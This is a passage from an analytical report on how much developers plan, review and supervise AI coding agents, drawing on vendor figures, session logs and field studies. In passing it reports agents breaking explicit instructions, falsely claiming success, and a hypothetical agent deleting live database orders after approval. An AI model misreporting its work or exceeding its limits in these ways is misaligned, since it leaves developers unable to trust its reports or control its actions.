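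A developer who can regenerate a failed program in minutes has little reason to spend hours understanding it. *Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a professional programmer who recommended writing the test cases by hand, letting a model generate the code freely, and treating the job as done when the tests pass. If a change went wrong, he advised restoring the last saved version and generating the code again.

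Better models strengthen the case for vibe coding. If faults become half as common, a reviewer has to read twice as much code to find each one. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy says coding agents improved sharply in December 2025. Before that, he found them only "kind of helpful".

Defenders can also argue that vibe-coded software often shouldn't be compared with carefully written software. In his review of 2025, quoted in the hostile blog post *vibecoding explained*, Karpathy wrote that vibe coding lets professionals create software that nobody would otherwise have written. One Reddit commenter had five such tools running on their own computer, none of them "remotely shippable" but all of them solving problems. Reading the code for tools like these might take more time than the tools are worth.

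### Where the argument runs out

Developers don't have time to read every change, so it makes sense to read less, for example only the riskiest changes. Dropping review altogether is justified only if tests of the software's behaviour also catch whatever problems reading would have caught.

Some faults don't show in ordinary use. Pimenova and colleagues quote a commenter who asked ChatGPT for a simple web application and found that it stored passwords as plain text. Users could have logged in without trouble, but anyone who obtained the database could have read every password. A test would catch this only if someone had thought of the risk, while someone reading the code might notice it anyway.

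Regenerating code cannot make up for weak tests. Suppose 30% of attempts are right, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 60% fail. A developer who regenerates the code until the tests pass will need 2.5 attempts on average, and a quarter of the programs accepted this way will be wrong. In general, if *r* is the share of attempts that are right and *w* the share that are wrong but pass, the wrong share among accepted programs is *w* / (*r* + *w*). Better tests or a better model would change that share, but more attempts don't.

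A new attempt can also break things that already worked. One livestreamer in the study by Chou and colleagues told the model "you just made this game worse" after a new feature broke older ones. A critic in the same study pointed out that rerolling works well for images because many images can satisfy one request, whereas in programming "one pixel off is a bug". The comparison with compilers is weak for a similar reason, since a compiler translates a language with defined rules, while a prompt leaves gaps that a model may fill differently each time.

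It is harder to predict to what extent better models will remove these objections. Fowler argues that neglecting the structure of code makes later changes harder for agents too, though he acknowledges that future models might cope with badly structured code. For now, he advises using vibe coding for disposable software used only by its author or a close group who understand the risks. This advice agrees with Karpathy's original post.

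### Engineers who ship unread code

A few experienced engineers go much further. StrongDM, which builds security software, set two rules for its AI team: people must not write code, and they must not review it (McCarthy, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, 2026). According to Zero Shot Press' *The Software Factory* (2026), the team had three members, and Justin McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, had two decades of experience building software.

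Willison notes that the programmer Dan Shapiro calls this level of AI use the "Dark Factory". Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* explains that the name comes from factories that robots can run with the lights off.

The team replaced reading the code with a large system of tests. StrongDM says people decide what the software should do, which situations, or scenarios, it must handle and what limits apply. Agents then write the code, run it through the scenarios and revise it until it behaves as intended. According to samsen-knowledge's *Software Factory paradigm*, the scenarios are stored outside the codebase so that the agents cannot write code to fit them.

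The team also had agents build working replicas of outside services, such as Okta for logins and Slack for messaging. Aktagon's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) reports that the team ran thousands of scenarios an hour against these replicas, without the fees or usage limits of the real services.

Results are scored as a rate of "satisfaction" instead of pass or fail. In the online shop, a scenario might have a customer place an order, correct the address and then cancel. If the customer would have got what they needed in 190 of 200 runs, satisfaction would be 95%. The score allows for some variation in how the software reaches a good result, but someone must decide whether 95% is enough, since that rate might be acceptable for a search page but would be alarming for refunds.

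All this testing is expensive, even when agents do all of it. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on model use has room to improve. That is about $20,000 per engineer in a month of 20 working days.

In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison asked how StrongDM's rule against reviewing code could be sensible when models are so prone to "inhuman mistakes". He was less surprised by its rule against writing code by hand, which he saw significant numbers of experienced developers adopting by January 2026. That trend isn't evidence that developers were also giving up code review.

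Aktagon objects that if the same AI technology writes and judges the software, it may have the same blind spots in both roles. Human-defined scenarios reduce this risk, but only for situations that someone thought to include. Code that works with a replica of Okta may also fail with the real service if the replica is wrong.

The Stanford Law School article objects that the approach reverses how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is unprepared for this. StrongDM could still take responsibility for its products if its tests gave it good reason to be confident in them, but a company's own description of its method is weak evidence that the tests do so.

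Peter Steinberger also leaves most of his code unread, but instead of using such infrastructure, he checks selectively and limits each change. Although he and the StrongDM team have stopped reading most or all of the code, they still plan, limit and check the agents' work. Karpathy, by contrast, asks for random changes on weekend projects until a bug disappears.

### What vibe coders do in practice

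In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) found that people calling themselves vibe coders did more checking than the name suggests. They searched YouTube and Twitch in March and April 2025, found 35 suitable videos, and chose five for close analysis. The five videos, totaling almost eight and a half hours, showed four developers explaining their thinking as they built fairly realistic projects. The researchers took notes under nine headings, including goals, debugging, expertise and trust.

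All four developers reviewed code frequently but seldom read it line by line. They looked at the size of the red and green areas in a diff, picked out function names and comments, and slowed down when something looked odd. One accepted many changes within two seconds because he could tell they were what he wanted. Another noticed that the model was drawing a diagram from basic parts when a library probably existed for the job.

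Sarkar and Drosos conclude that expertise remained essential but moved from writing code to evaluating and directing it. Their sample included no one without programming experience, so it could hardly have shown that beginners can do without expertise. They also chose videos of serious projects in which developers often reflected aloud, which may favour careful developers.

Chou and colleagues looked for more variety. They analysed seven livestreamed or lightly edited sessions, totalling about 16 hours and 254 prompts, and 13 opinion videos. They first searched for "vibe coding", then for people with no experience. They developed their categories from the videos as they went and stopped when further videos added nothing new.

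Four of the seven people in the coding sessions read diffs or code. All four were professional programmers, though two of them accepted every change. Of the three who never read any, one was a professional working partly outside their field and two had no professional training. Seven people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that people who could understand the code usually looked at it.

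One of the untrained coders never opened a file in nearly five hours. Over about an hour, this person sent 31 prompts in a row that contained only error messages. When they ran into a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, they suggested adding delays, which can hide the fault without removing it. A professional would probably have controlled access to the shared data instead. In another session, a trained programmer doubted the model's report that all tests passed, inspected the program's values while it ran, and found a bug.

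The two coders who relied most on AI and had less relevant background repeated a request without new information in nearly 40% of their prompts. The share was typically below 20% for those who inspected code more often. Reading the code may have helped them write better prompts, or having more knowledge may have led them to do both. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Pimenova and colleagues analysed 46 Reddit discussions and 88 LinkedIn posts about vibe coding, collected in May 2025 with more than 5,000 comments, and interviewed 11 people who had tried it. Ten of the interviewees had at least four years of programming experience and one had none. In their account, vibe coding centres on talking with an AI, creating together with it, and flow, the absorbed state in which work feels effortless. How much people let the AI decide depends on how much they trust it.

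The interviewees disagreed about whether vibe coders should read the code. One said a vibe coder would ideally not interact with the code at all, while another recommended reading it line by line and testing what it does. Careful review can interrupt the flow that attracts people to vibe coding, so some ask a model to audit the code instead. The researchers deliberately did not count how many people held each view.

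The two video studies are harder to interpret because the developers were performing for an audience. One streamer announced that he would accept everything "without even reading", but Chou and colleagues noted that he did read code during the session. In one of the videos that Sarkar and Drosos analysed, a developer planned to review a simple web page before releasing it, and a viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding". Streamers may exaggerate their carelessness to fit the vibe coding label, or skip tests to avoid slowing down a video.

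The wider literature also describes a range of oversight. Siddeeq and colleagues drew on 172 sources for information about working methods, and 82 of these described testing or other validation as a core part of the process. These counts do not show how often vibe coders test their work, because they reflect only what the sources report, and some of the sources concern AI-assisted programming in general.

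Much of this overlap with professional practice comes from how researchers chose participants. Sarkar and Drosos included anyone who called their own work vibe coding, and many such people read code. The strict definition excludes them, and the remaining vibe coders work very differently from the nine developers in the study by Huang and colleagues who reviewed every change. Between these extremes, vibe coders and professionals differ in degree. A vibe coder who glances at the shape of a diff does much the same as a professional who reads only function names to get through a large change.

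The same person may also move along this range as the stakes change. Across all the material Pimenova and colleagues collected, people distinguished between projects they would vibe code and projects they would not. In the Reddit discussion that mentioned the five unshippable tools, someone also warned that projects involving passwords, personal data or other people's time need more serious thought.

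## What vendors' autonomy figures measure

Companies that sell coding agents publish figures on how long the agents run, how often users let them act without asking permission, and how many tasks they finish unaided. Most of these figures measure what happens between a prompt and the agent's next stop, but developers exercise much of their control by planning before the prompt and reviewing after the stop. The figures can therefore suggest that developers hand over far more control than the field studies found.

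### How long agents run

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, measured how long Claude Code works on a prompt before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls each such stretch a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

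An invented example shows how the longest runs can double in length while the median stays the same. Suppose users complete 10,000 turns in each of two months:

| Length of turn | Turns in October | Turns in January |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 minutes | 3,980 | 3,980 |
| 24 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| 48 minutes | 0 | 20 |

The median is 45 seconds in both months because more than half of the turns take exactly 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile doubles from 24 to 48 minutes because the 9,990th turn, counting from the shortest, is among the 20 that changed. A single enthusiastic user could account for all 20. The average turn grows by about three seconds.

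Suppose that newcomers add another 10,000 turns in February, none longer than five minutes, while the existing users repeat their January turns. The 99.9th percentile is now the 19,980th turn, which takes five minutes, so the figure falls sharply even though the existing users haven't changed how they work.

Anthropic's real data have some of these features. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The company suggests this was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

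The length of a turn also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic had recently released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If generating output took all of a 45-minute turn, the same work would take 18 minutes in this mode, and the agent would appear less autonomous. Agents that divide a job among several helpers working at once also finish sooner.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It notes that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. For its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns against comparing that figure directly with turn length.

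The conclusion is plausible, but the gap may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. An agent can do several hours of human work in a 40-minute turn. A developer also has good reason not to let an agent work unsupervised on five-hour tasks if it fails at half of them, particularly if the failures are hard to spot.

Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise counts the agent's actions per prompt, so the agent's speed doesn't affect the measure. It covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. People who leave the planning to the agent therefore tend to get longer runs.

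But longer runs are also associated with better direction. Someone who directs an agent precisely can reasonably let it do more before checking. A prompt from someone rated an expert at the task set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. A model assigned these ratings based on how precisely people framed their directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. After allowing for differences such as the kind of work and the model used, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over four steps, that is a difference of about 41%, much smaller than the raw gap.

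The June study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with the agent while it works. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a substantial share of activity, and it is probably where agents have the most autonomy. Run lengths and action counts also exclude the time a developer spends planning before the prompt or reading the diff after the agent stops. They don't show whether the developer watched all of a 45-minute run or walked away.

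### Automatic approval and interruptions

In the February study, Anthropic also counted the interactive sessions in which users let Claude Code take every action without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic sees this as a gradual build-up of trust. However, the data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the increase may come from people learning how to change the setting.

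Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this to mean that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. It also suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks that need more human input.

People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than keeping control. A model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in another 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

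The agent also stops on its own to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). A developer who approves every action automatically may therefore still make some of the main design decisions. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

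Vendors' autonomy figures don't show whether anyone reviewed the code. In a 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code also often approved at least one type of action without close review. A developer could therefore use automatic approval during a session and still read every line of the diff at the end.

Any later rise in automatic approval will also be harder to interpret. Auto mode is now the default, so a session without manual approval may only mean that the user didn't change the settings. The second model also still checks the agent's actions.

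Anthropic could examine only single actions, not whole sessions, from customers who build their own agents on its models. In a sample of almost a million actions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample. The classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, which would make the 73% too high. But Anthropic cannot see reviews that happen later in a customer's own systems, so an action that appears unsupervised may still lead to code that somebody reads.

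### Tasks completed without help

Run length and approval settings are weak evidence of whether the work succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) instead estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for the company's own researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The hours refer to human effort, as in METR's time horizon.

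The total covers only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not all their work. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the increase can't be attributed to better agents alone. The mix of tasks can greatly affect the success rate. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models and serving them to users. If a team delegated equal numbers of each, the combined rate would be 52%. If it switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 68% with no improvement in the agents.

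A low rate is also easy to misread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* states, in its description of Udinmwen (2026), that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks of the second kind. But the 75% would also include tasks that agents completed with some help. Suppose agents finish 25 of 100 tasks alone and another 50 after a correction or two. The unaided rate is 25%, but the agents failed only 25 tasks, and a developer who supervises them gets 75 finished tasks instead of 25.

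Help of this kind was common in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published two months earlier. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. OpenAI concluded that agents still needed significant human steering, especially on complex tasks. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, the published success rates were too high.

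"Without intervention" describes only the period between handing over a task and getting a result. The researcher may have specified the task in detail beforehand and may test the result thoroughly afterwards. OpenAI reported in September that people still set research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers work at a company that builds coding agents, so other developers may delegate different work and have less success.

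### Agent-workdays

The September report also compares agents' total running time with human working time. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every eight-hour workday of human labour. One researcher would reach this ratio by working for eight hours and having four agents run for 6.2 hours each.

The figure measures running time, whether or not the results were useful. If three of those four agents spent the day on an approach the researcher later discarded, the ratio would still be 3.1. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of "research output". OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, an essay for business customers, repeats the ratio while arguing that more capable models make more work worth doing. It correctly refers to agents' effort and adds that people still set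 research priorities, but readers could easily mistake three days of effort for three days of results.

A rising ratio suggests that developers watch each agent less, because a person with four agents running at once cannot watch them all closely. Developers could compensate with better plans, automatic checks and reviews at the end, but the ratio doesn't show whether they do.

Researchers' spending on agents has grown even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August, and EconoTimes reports $2,400 a day for October. OpenAI says such increases can come from more activity, a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and harnesses behave.

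### Shares of code and long demonstrations

Some companies report how much of their code AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. He said engineers then reviewed and accepted this code, so people kept control in the process he described. The figure covers only new code, so it doesn't measure time spent on design, testing or maintaining existing code. It also doesn't distinguish a function that an agent planned and wrote alone from a line that autocomplete finished for an engineer who already knew what to type.

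The share could even reach 100% without any loss of control, as long as developers still planned and reviewed the work.

Counting lines can also mislead about how much work gets done. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*) looked at the charts in OpenAI's November report. Read naively, the growth in lines changed per contributor would mean that researchers had become about eight times as productive, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 doubted that lines of code track productivity closely. The number of experiments also depends on the supply of computing power, so its levelling off doesn't prove that the extra code was useless.

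Companies also publish demonstrations in which agents work for hours or days. In January 2026, Cursor reported that its agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Such a run can show that agents can keep working on one project for that long. But companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and readers can't calculate a success rate from one example without knowing how many runs were attempted.

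People had also chosen the goal and built the system that coordinated the agents. The goal was unusually well defined, because public standards describe in detail how a browser should handle a web page. A developer at the online shop has no such standard for deciding which deliveries should be free. Even a working browser would not show that agents could have found out about the courier's charge for garden furniture.

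### What Anthropic's own engineers delegate

Anthropic has also studied how its own staff use its agent. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and had a model analyse 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August that year.

On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The first figure is higher because most of the use was collaborative, with people directing Claude and checking its output. An engineer might use it to explain a codebase, suggest designs and draft a function without handing over any complete task.

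People may have understood "fully delegate" differently, since Anthropic acknowledges that it could mean no checking or only light oversight. The answer options were also broad. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the study's questionnaire, lists 0–20% as the lowest option for the same question about the year ahead. If the question about current work had the same options, people who could delegate none of their work gave the same answer as people who could delegate a fifth of it.

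The interviews help explain the low figure. Engineers delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained, boring or low-stakes. One used Claude wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", and another delegated throwaway code but kept design and conceptually difficult problems for themselves. Some tasks were not worth explaining to Claude. One engineer said they probably wouldn't use it for anything they expected to take less than ten minutes, and another found it quicker to do the work than to describe everything they knew about the team's code.

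People generally kept for themselves strategic thinking and design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowledge of the organisation. Many said they changed what they delegated as models improved. One person thought that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing code to reviewing and revising it.

In August 2025, most Claude Code users in the same workforce said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. The workforce's transcripts could easily suggest the opposite, because on the following measures the agent became much more autonomous between February and August. The average longest chain of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 per transcript. The number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the average difficulty of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

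Both results can be right, because an agent can take 21 actions in a row on a change that the engineer specified beforehand and will read afterwards. People stepped in less often during the work, according to the logs, and they explained in the interviews why they still check.

The respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous. About half responded to posts on internal message channels, and the rest replied to direct messages, which had a 31% response rate. Anthropic warns that such respondents may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. Their low estimate of what they could delegate is more credible because it goes against that bias. The estimate is also more than a year old, and the best models they had were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

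A newer Anthropic survey asked instead how much of their work users thought AI could handle. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports that of roughly 9,700 respondents, 33% put the share between 30% and 60% of their tasks, 14% put it between 60% and 90%, and about 4% thought Claude could do their entire job. These groups total 51%, so the headline is right only if almost everyone in the 30–60% group meant at least half. The survey also included people who use Claude only for chat or office work, and users who think AI could handle a task don't necessarily let it do so unchecked.

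### Where the figures conflict with the field studies

Company logs don't rely on self-report, and they contain events too rare for a small study to encounter. Huang and colleagues watched 13 people for 45 minutes each, so they could not have seen a longer run. Even in Anthropic's data, only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long. A few developers may already have been working in ways that such short sessions could not capture.

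The companies also published many of the caveats needed to interpret their figures. Anthropic says that turn length is an imperfect proxy for autonomy and that its data come from a single provider. OpenAI warns that the mix of delegated tasks may have changed. Other people tend to leave out these caveats when they repeat the figures.

Some figures appear to conflict because they count different units. The median developer observed by Huang and colleagues had the agent carry out an average of 1.8 steps per prompt, while a typical prompt in Anthropic's logs sets off around ten actions. A step was an item in the developer's instructions, whereas an action is a single operation by the agent. An agent might take eight actions to carry out the one step "add a score field" by searching for the right file, reading three others, making two edits and running the tests twice.

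The logs and the field studies are largely consistent in showing that people make most of the planning decisions, but they are less consistent on monitoring. Anthropic interprets frequent interruptions by experienced users as a sign of active monitoring, whereas most of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues in 2025 rarely watched their agents during a run. The interruption rate doesn't show how closely users watch, because a user might interrupt after watching every action or after glancing at the screen once.

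Vendors' figures and developer studies conflict most clearly on what agents can do alone. Few of the developers Huang and colleagues surveyed in 2025 thought agents could produce finished code in one attempt. A year later, OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention. The settings differ and the newer agents are better, but the result counts against any general claim that agents need correction during every substantial task.

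Vendors' autonomy figures are not evidence against the claim that developers keep control of coding agents. Such evidence would have to show that developers accepted agents' work without planning, reading or testing it, and none of these figures measures that. Independent session logs, which link conversations to the code people kept, come closer.

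## Whether developers do what they say

Most of the evidence that developers plan, limit and check an agent's work comes from their own accounts or from sessions with a researcher watching. People may describe how they intend to work rather than how they do work, and they may take more care in front of an observer. Researchers can compare these accounts with session logs, screen recordings and experiments, although none directly records whether a developer understood a change.

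### What SWE-chat records

SWE-chat is a collection of real coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues at Stanford released in April 2026 and extended in September. Developers opt in by installing a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session's transcript on a separate branch of the project and links it to the resulting commits. It also takes snapshots of the code during the session, so it can attribute each committed line to the person or the agent. The researchers search GitHub for public repositories that contain these records. By September they had sessions from 589 users and 707 repositories, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

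Agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions. People and agents shared the writing in 33.9%, and people wrote everything in the remaining quarter. SWE-chat's project website, *Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* (2026), shows the 14-day rolling share of agent-written sessions rising from 18.3% in February to 52.6% on 4 September.

Baumann and colleagues call these sessions, about half of the recent ones, vibe coding, but that label may not mean the developers gave up control. Huang and colleagues observed a developer with 20 years of experience who, while debugging a production test suite, read every change and had the agent type all the corrections. That session would very probably count as vibe coding in SWE-chat.

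An invented example shows what the logs can and cannot distinguish. Suppose an agent writes a 20-line change to the online shop's order form, and five developers handle it differently:

| What the developer does | Committed lines by the agent | Objection in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every line, finds nothing wrong and commits | 100% | None |
| Commits without reading anything | 100% | None |
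| Reads every line and asks the agent to restore an error message | 100% | A correction |
| Reads no code, tries the form and reports that it crashes | 100% | A failure report |
| Reads every line and retypes one by hand | 95% | None |

Only the last developer avoids the vibe coding label, and the first two leave identical records.

SWE-chat's figures also describe sessions rather than people, and each user contributed about 30 sessions on average, so a few prolific users can have a large effect. About 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. SWE-chat did not select users for professional experience. Its users are early adopters working on public code, whereas many professionals work on private code under company rules. The rise since February may partly reflect newcomers, because the number of repositories more than tripled between the two releases.

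SWE-chat leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away everything the agent produced, because those sessions never reach the repository. This makes developers look less strict than they are, since rejecting all of an agent's work is one of the clearest ways to exercise control.

### How often users object

Users' replies are more informative than the authorship figures. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues analysed, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken in 45.7% of turns. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. Agents stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

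The pushback rate was about 46% whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code. People who write none of the code themselves therefore seem to object as often as those who write some of it, which suggests they don't simply accept everything the agent produces. In sessions where the agent wrote all the committed code, users committed only 65% of the lines it produced.

A language model labelled the pushback, and it agreed with human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If its errors were equally likely in both directions, the true rate would be a little over 40%. The category also includes changes of mind, such as a user deciding halfway through to skip the tests, which give little evidence of whether anyone checked the agent's work. A user who reports a failure has run the program but may not have read the code.

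At least some users evidently read Claude Code's plan and stop the agent before it changes anything. Claude Code calls a particular tool when it has finished a plan and is ready to start on the code. That call accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, combined SWE-chat's first release with logs from another tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. They used a model to find episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 38% of the 16,118 episodes found, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, such as a request to make only a minimal database change. In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early.

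Both figures are indirect evidence of control. An agent can break an explicit limit only if the developer has set one, and the developer usually has to check something to discover that the agent has falsely reported success. The logs showed how the problem was resolved in only 9% of episodes, and in 91% of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

However, this method can find only the problems that developers noticed and mentioned. A session would produce no episodes if the developer checked nothing, or if they fixed the code by hand without mentioning it. The logs are therefore evidence that users often correct agents, but they can't be used to work out what share of the agents' mistakes users catch.

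### What recordings of screens and eyes add

Screen recordings can capture some of the checking that doesn't appear in logs. In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded ten experienced web developers for *Beyond the Prompt* as they added features to an application of about 67,000 lines of code that they had never seen. The developers used GitHub Copilot for up to two and a quarter hours. The researchers counted how many of 136 automated tests each developer's work passed, and asked each developer to explain their process and how their solution worked.

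Four developers did well on both measures. They spent 24.7% of their time watching the agent and 1.5% with source code open, which would be about 33 minutes and two minutes of a full-length session. They also checked the running application more than the other participants did. The researchers counted inspection of proposed changes separately, so these developers may still have read diffs before accepting them. Even so, they seem to have kept control mainly by following what the agent did and trying out the result.

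Another developer passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." In almost 30% of their prompts, this developer asked the agent to check its own work. Across the ten participants, those who understood their solutions less well asked the agent for checks more often (in 21.9% of prompts, compared with 15.2% for those who understood them better). The two groups that asked for the most checks also spent the least time running tests themselves. A developer who tells an interviewer that the output is always verified may mean that the agent verifies it.

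Ten people are too few to show how common any of this is. The setting gave participants little reason to read the code. They had to pass the tests for one task before starting the next, they were short of time, and they would not have to maintain the application afterwards. Participants may also have had a window open without reading it.

Developers can also pay more attention when reviewing code than they report. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before AI coding tools became common, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so the code itself could not explain any difference in how participants reviewed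 labelled and unlabelled passages.

Twenty participants reported no change in how they evaluated the labelled code. Yet participants' eyes rested longer on labelled passages, by up to 60% for more complex code. The distances their eyes jumped, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. These findings are compatible, since a reviewer can apply the same criteria more slowly, and a highlighted label may attract attention by itself. The participants were reviewing about 77 lines at a time in a laboratory, with nothing else to do. The experiment shows that professionals can give AI-labelled code extra attention, but it did not test whether they still do so at the end of a day spent supervising agents.

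### Reading the code and approving the actions

Code review covers the changes an agent leaves in the files, but an agent can also do damage while making them. Suppose the agent working on the order form needs clean data for a test and asks to run a script called "reset-data". The developer approves, and the script deletes last week's orders from the live database. The diff contains only the correct new lines, so even a careful code review would find nothing wrong.

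Wu and colleagues asked the same people about both kinds of check. They recruited users of coding agents through social media, referrals and the research platform Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were duplicates, failed attention checks or were completed implausibly fast. The largest group of respondents had three to five years of programming experience, and 43% answered as industry developers or interns.

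Of the 52% of respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and careful reviewers' odds of doing this could plausibly have been anywhere from 59% lower to 42% higher than the others'. The survey doesn't rule out a link between the two habits, but it does show that many developers who say they review code carefully are less careful about some actions.

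The measure is easy to meet, since a developer who scrutinises every command but lets the agent look things up on the internet would count, and that may be a sensible policy. Respondents most often skipped close review when approving internet access and connected tools (36%), and least often when approving the reading of secrets or other sensitive files (21%). Those who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

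Respondents who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Approving freely may also lead to more incidents to report. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did, which fits poorly with the expectation that higher stakes bring closer supervision.

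Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. All of these findings are self-reports too, so they show inconsistencies in what developers say, not differences between what they say and what they do. But respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness, so the admissions are more credible than the claims of careful review.

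### How people answer permission requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied approvals more closely. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

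In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions in general, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The answers about reading requests are more specific, so they are probably a better guide to what respondents do.

In interviews, practitioners described how their attention faded. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another, who had three hours to deliver something, said "I'm not going to read anything" and released the result when it worked in testing. A third, who sometimes bypassed permission requests, said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

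In the survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they took more care when a request was unexpected. 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never let it act as the system's administrator. Several interviewees paid less attention inside a sandbox because the agent could do less harm there. It is reasonable to focus limited attention on the more dangerous requests, provided people recognise them.

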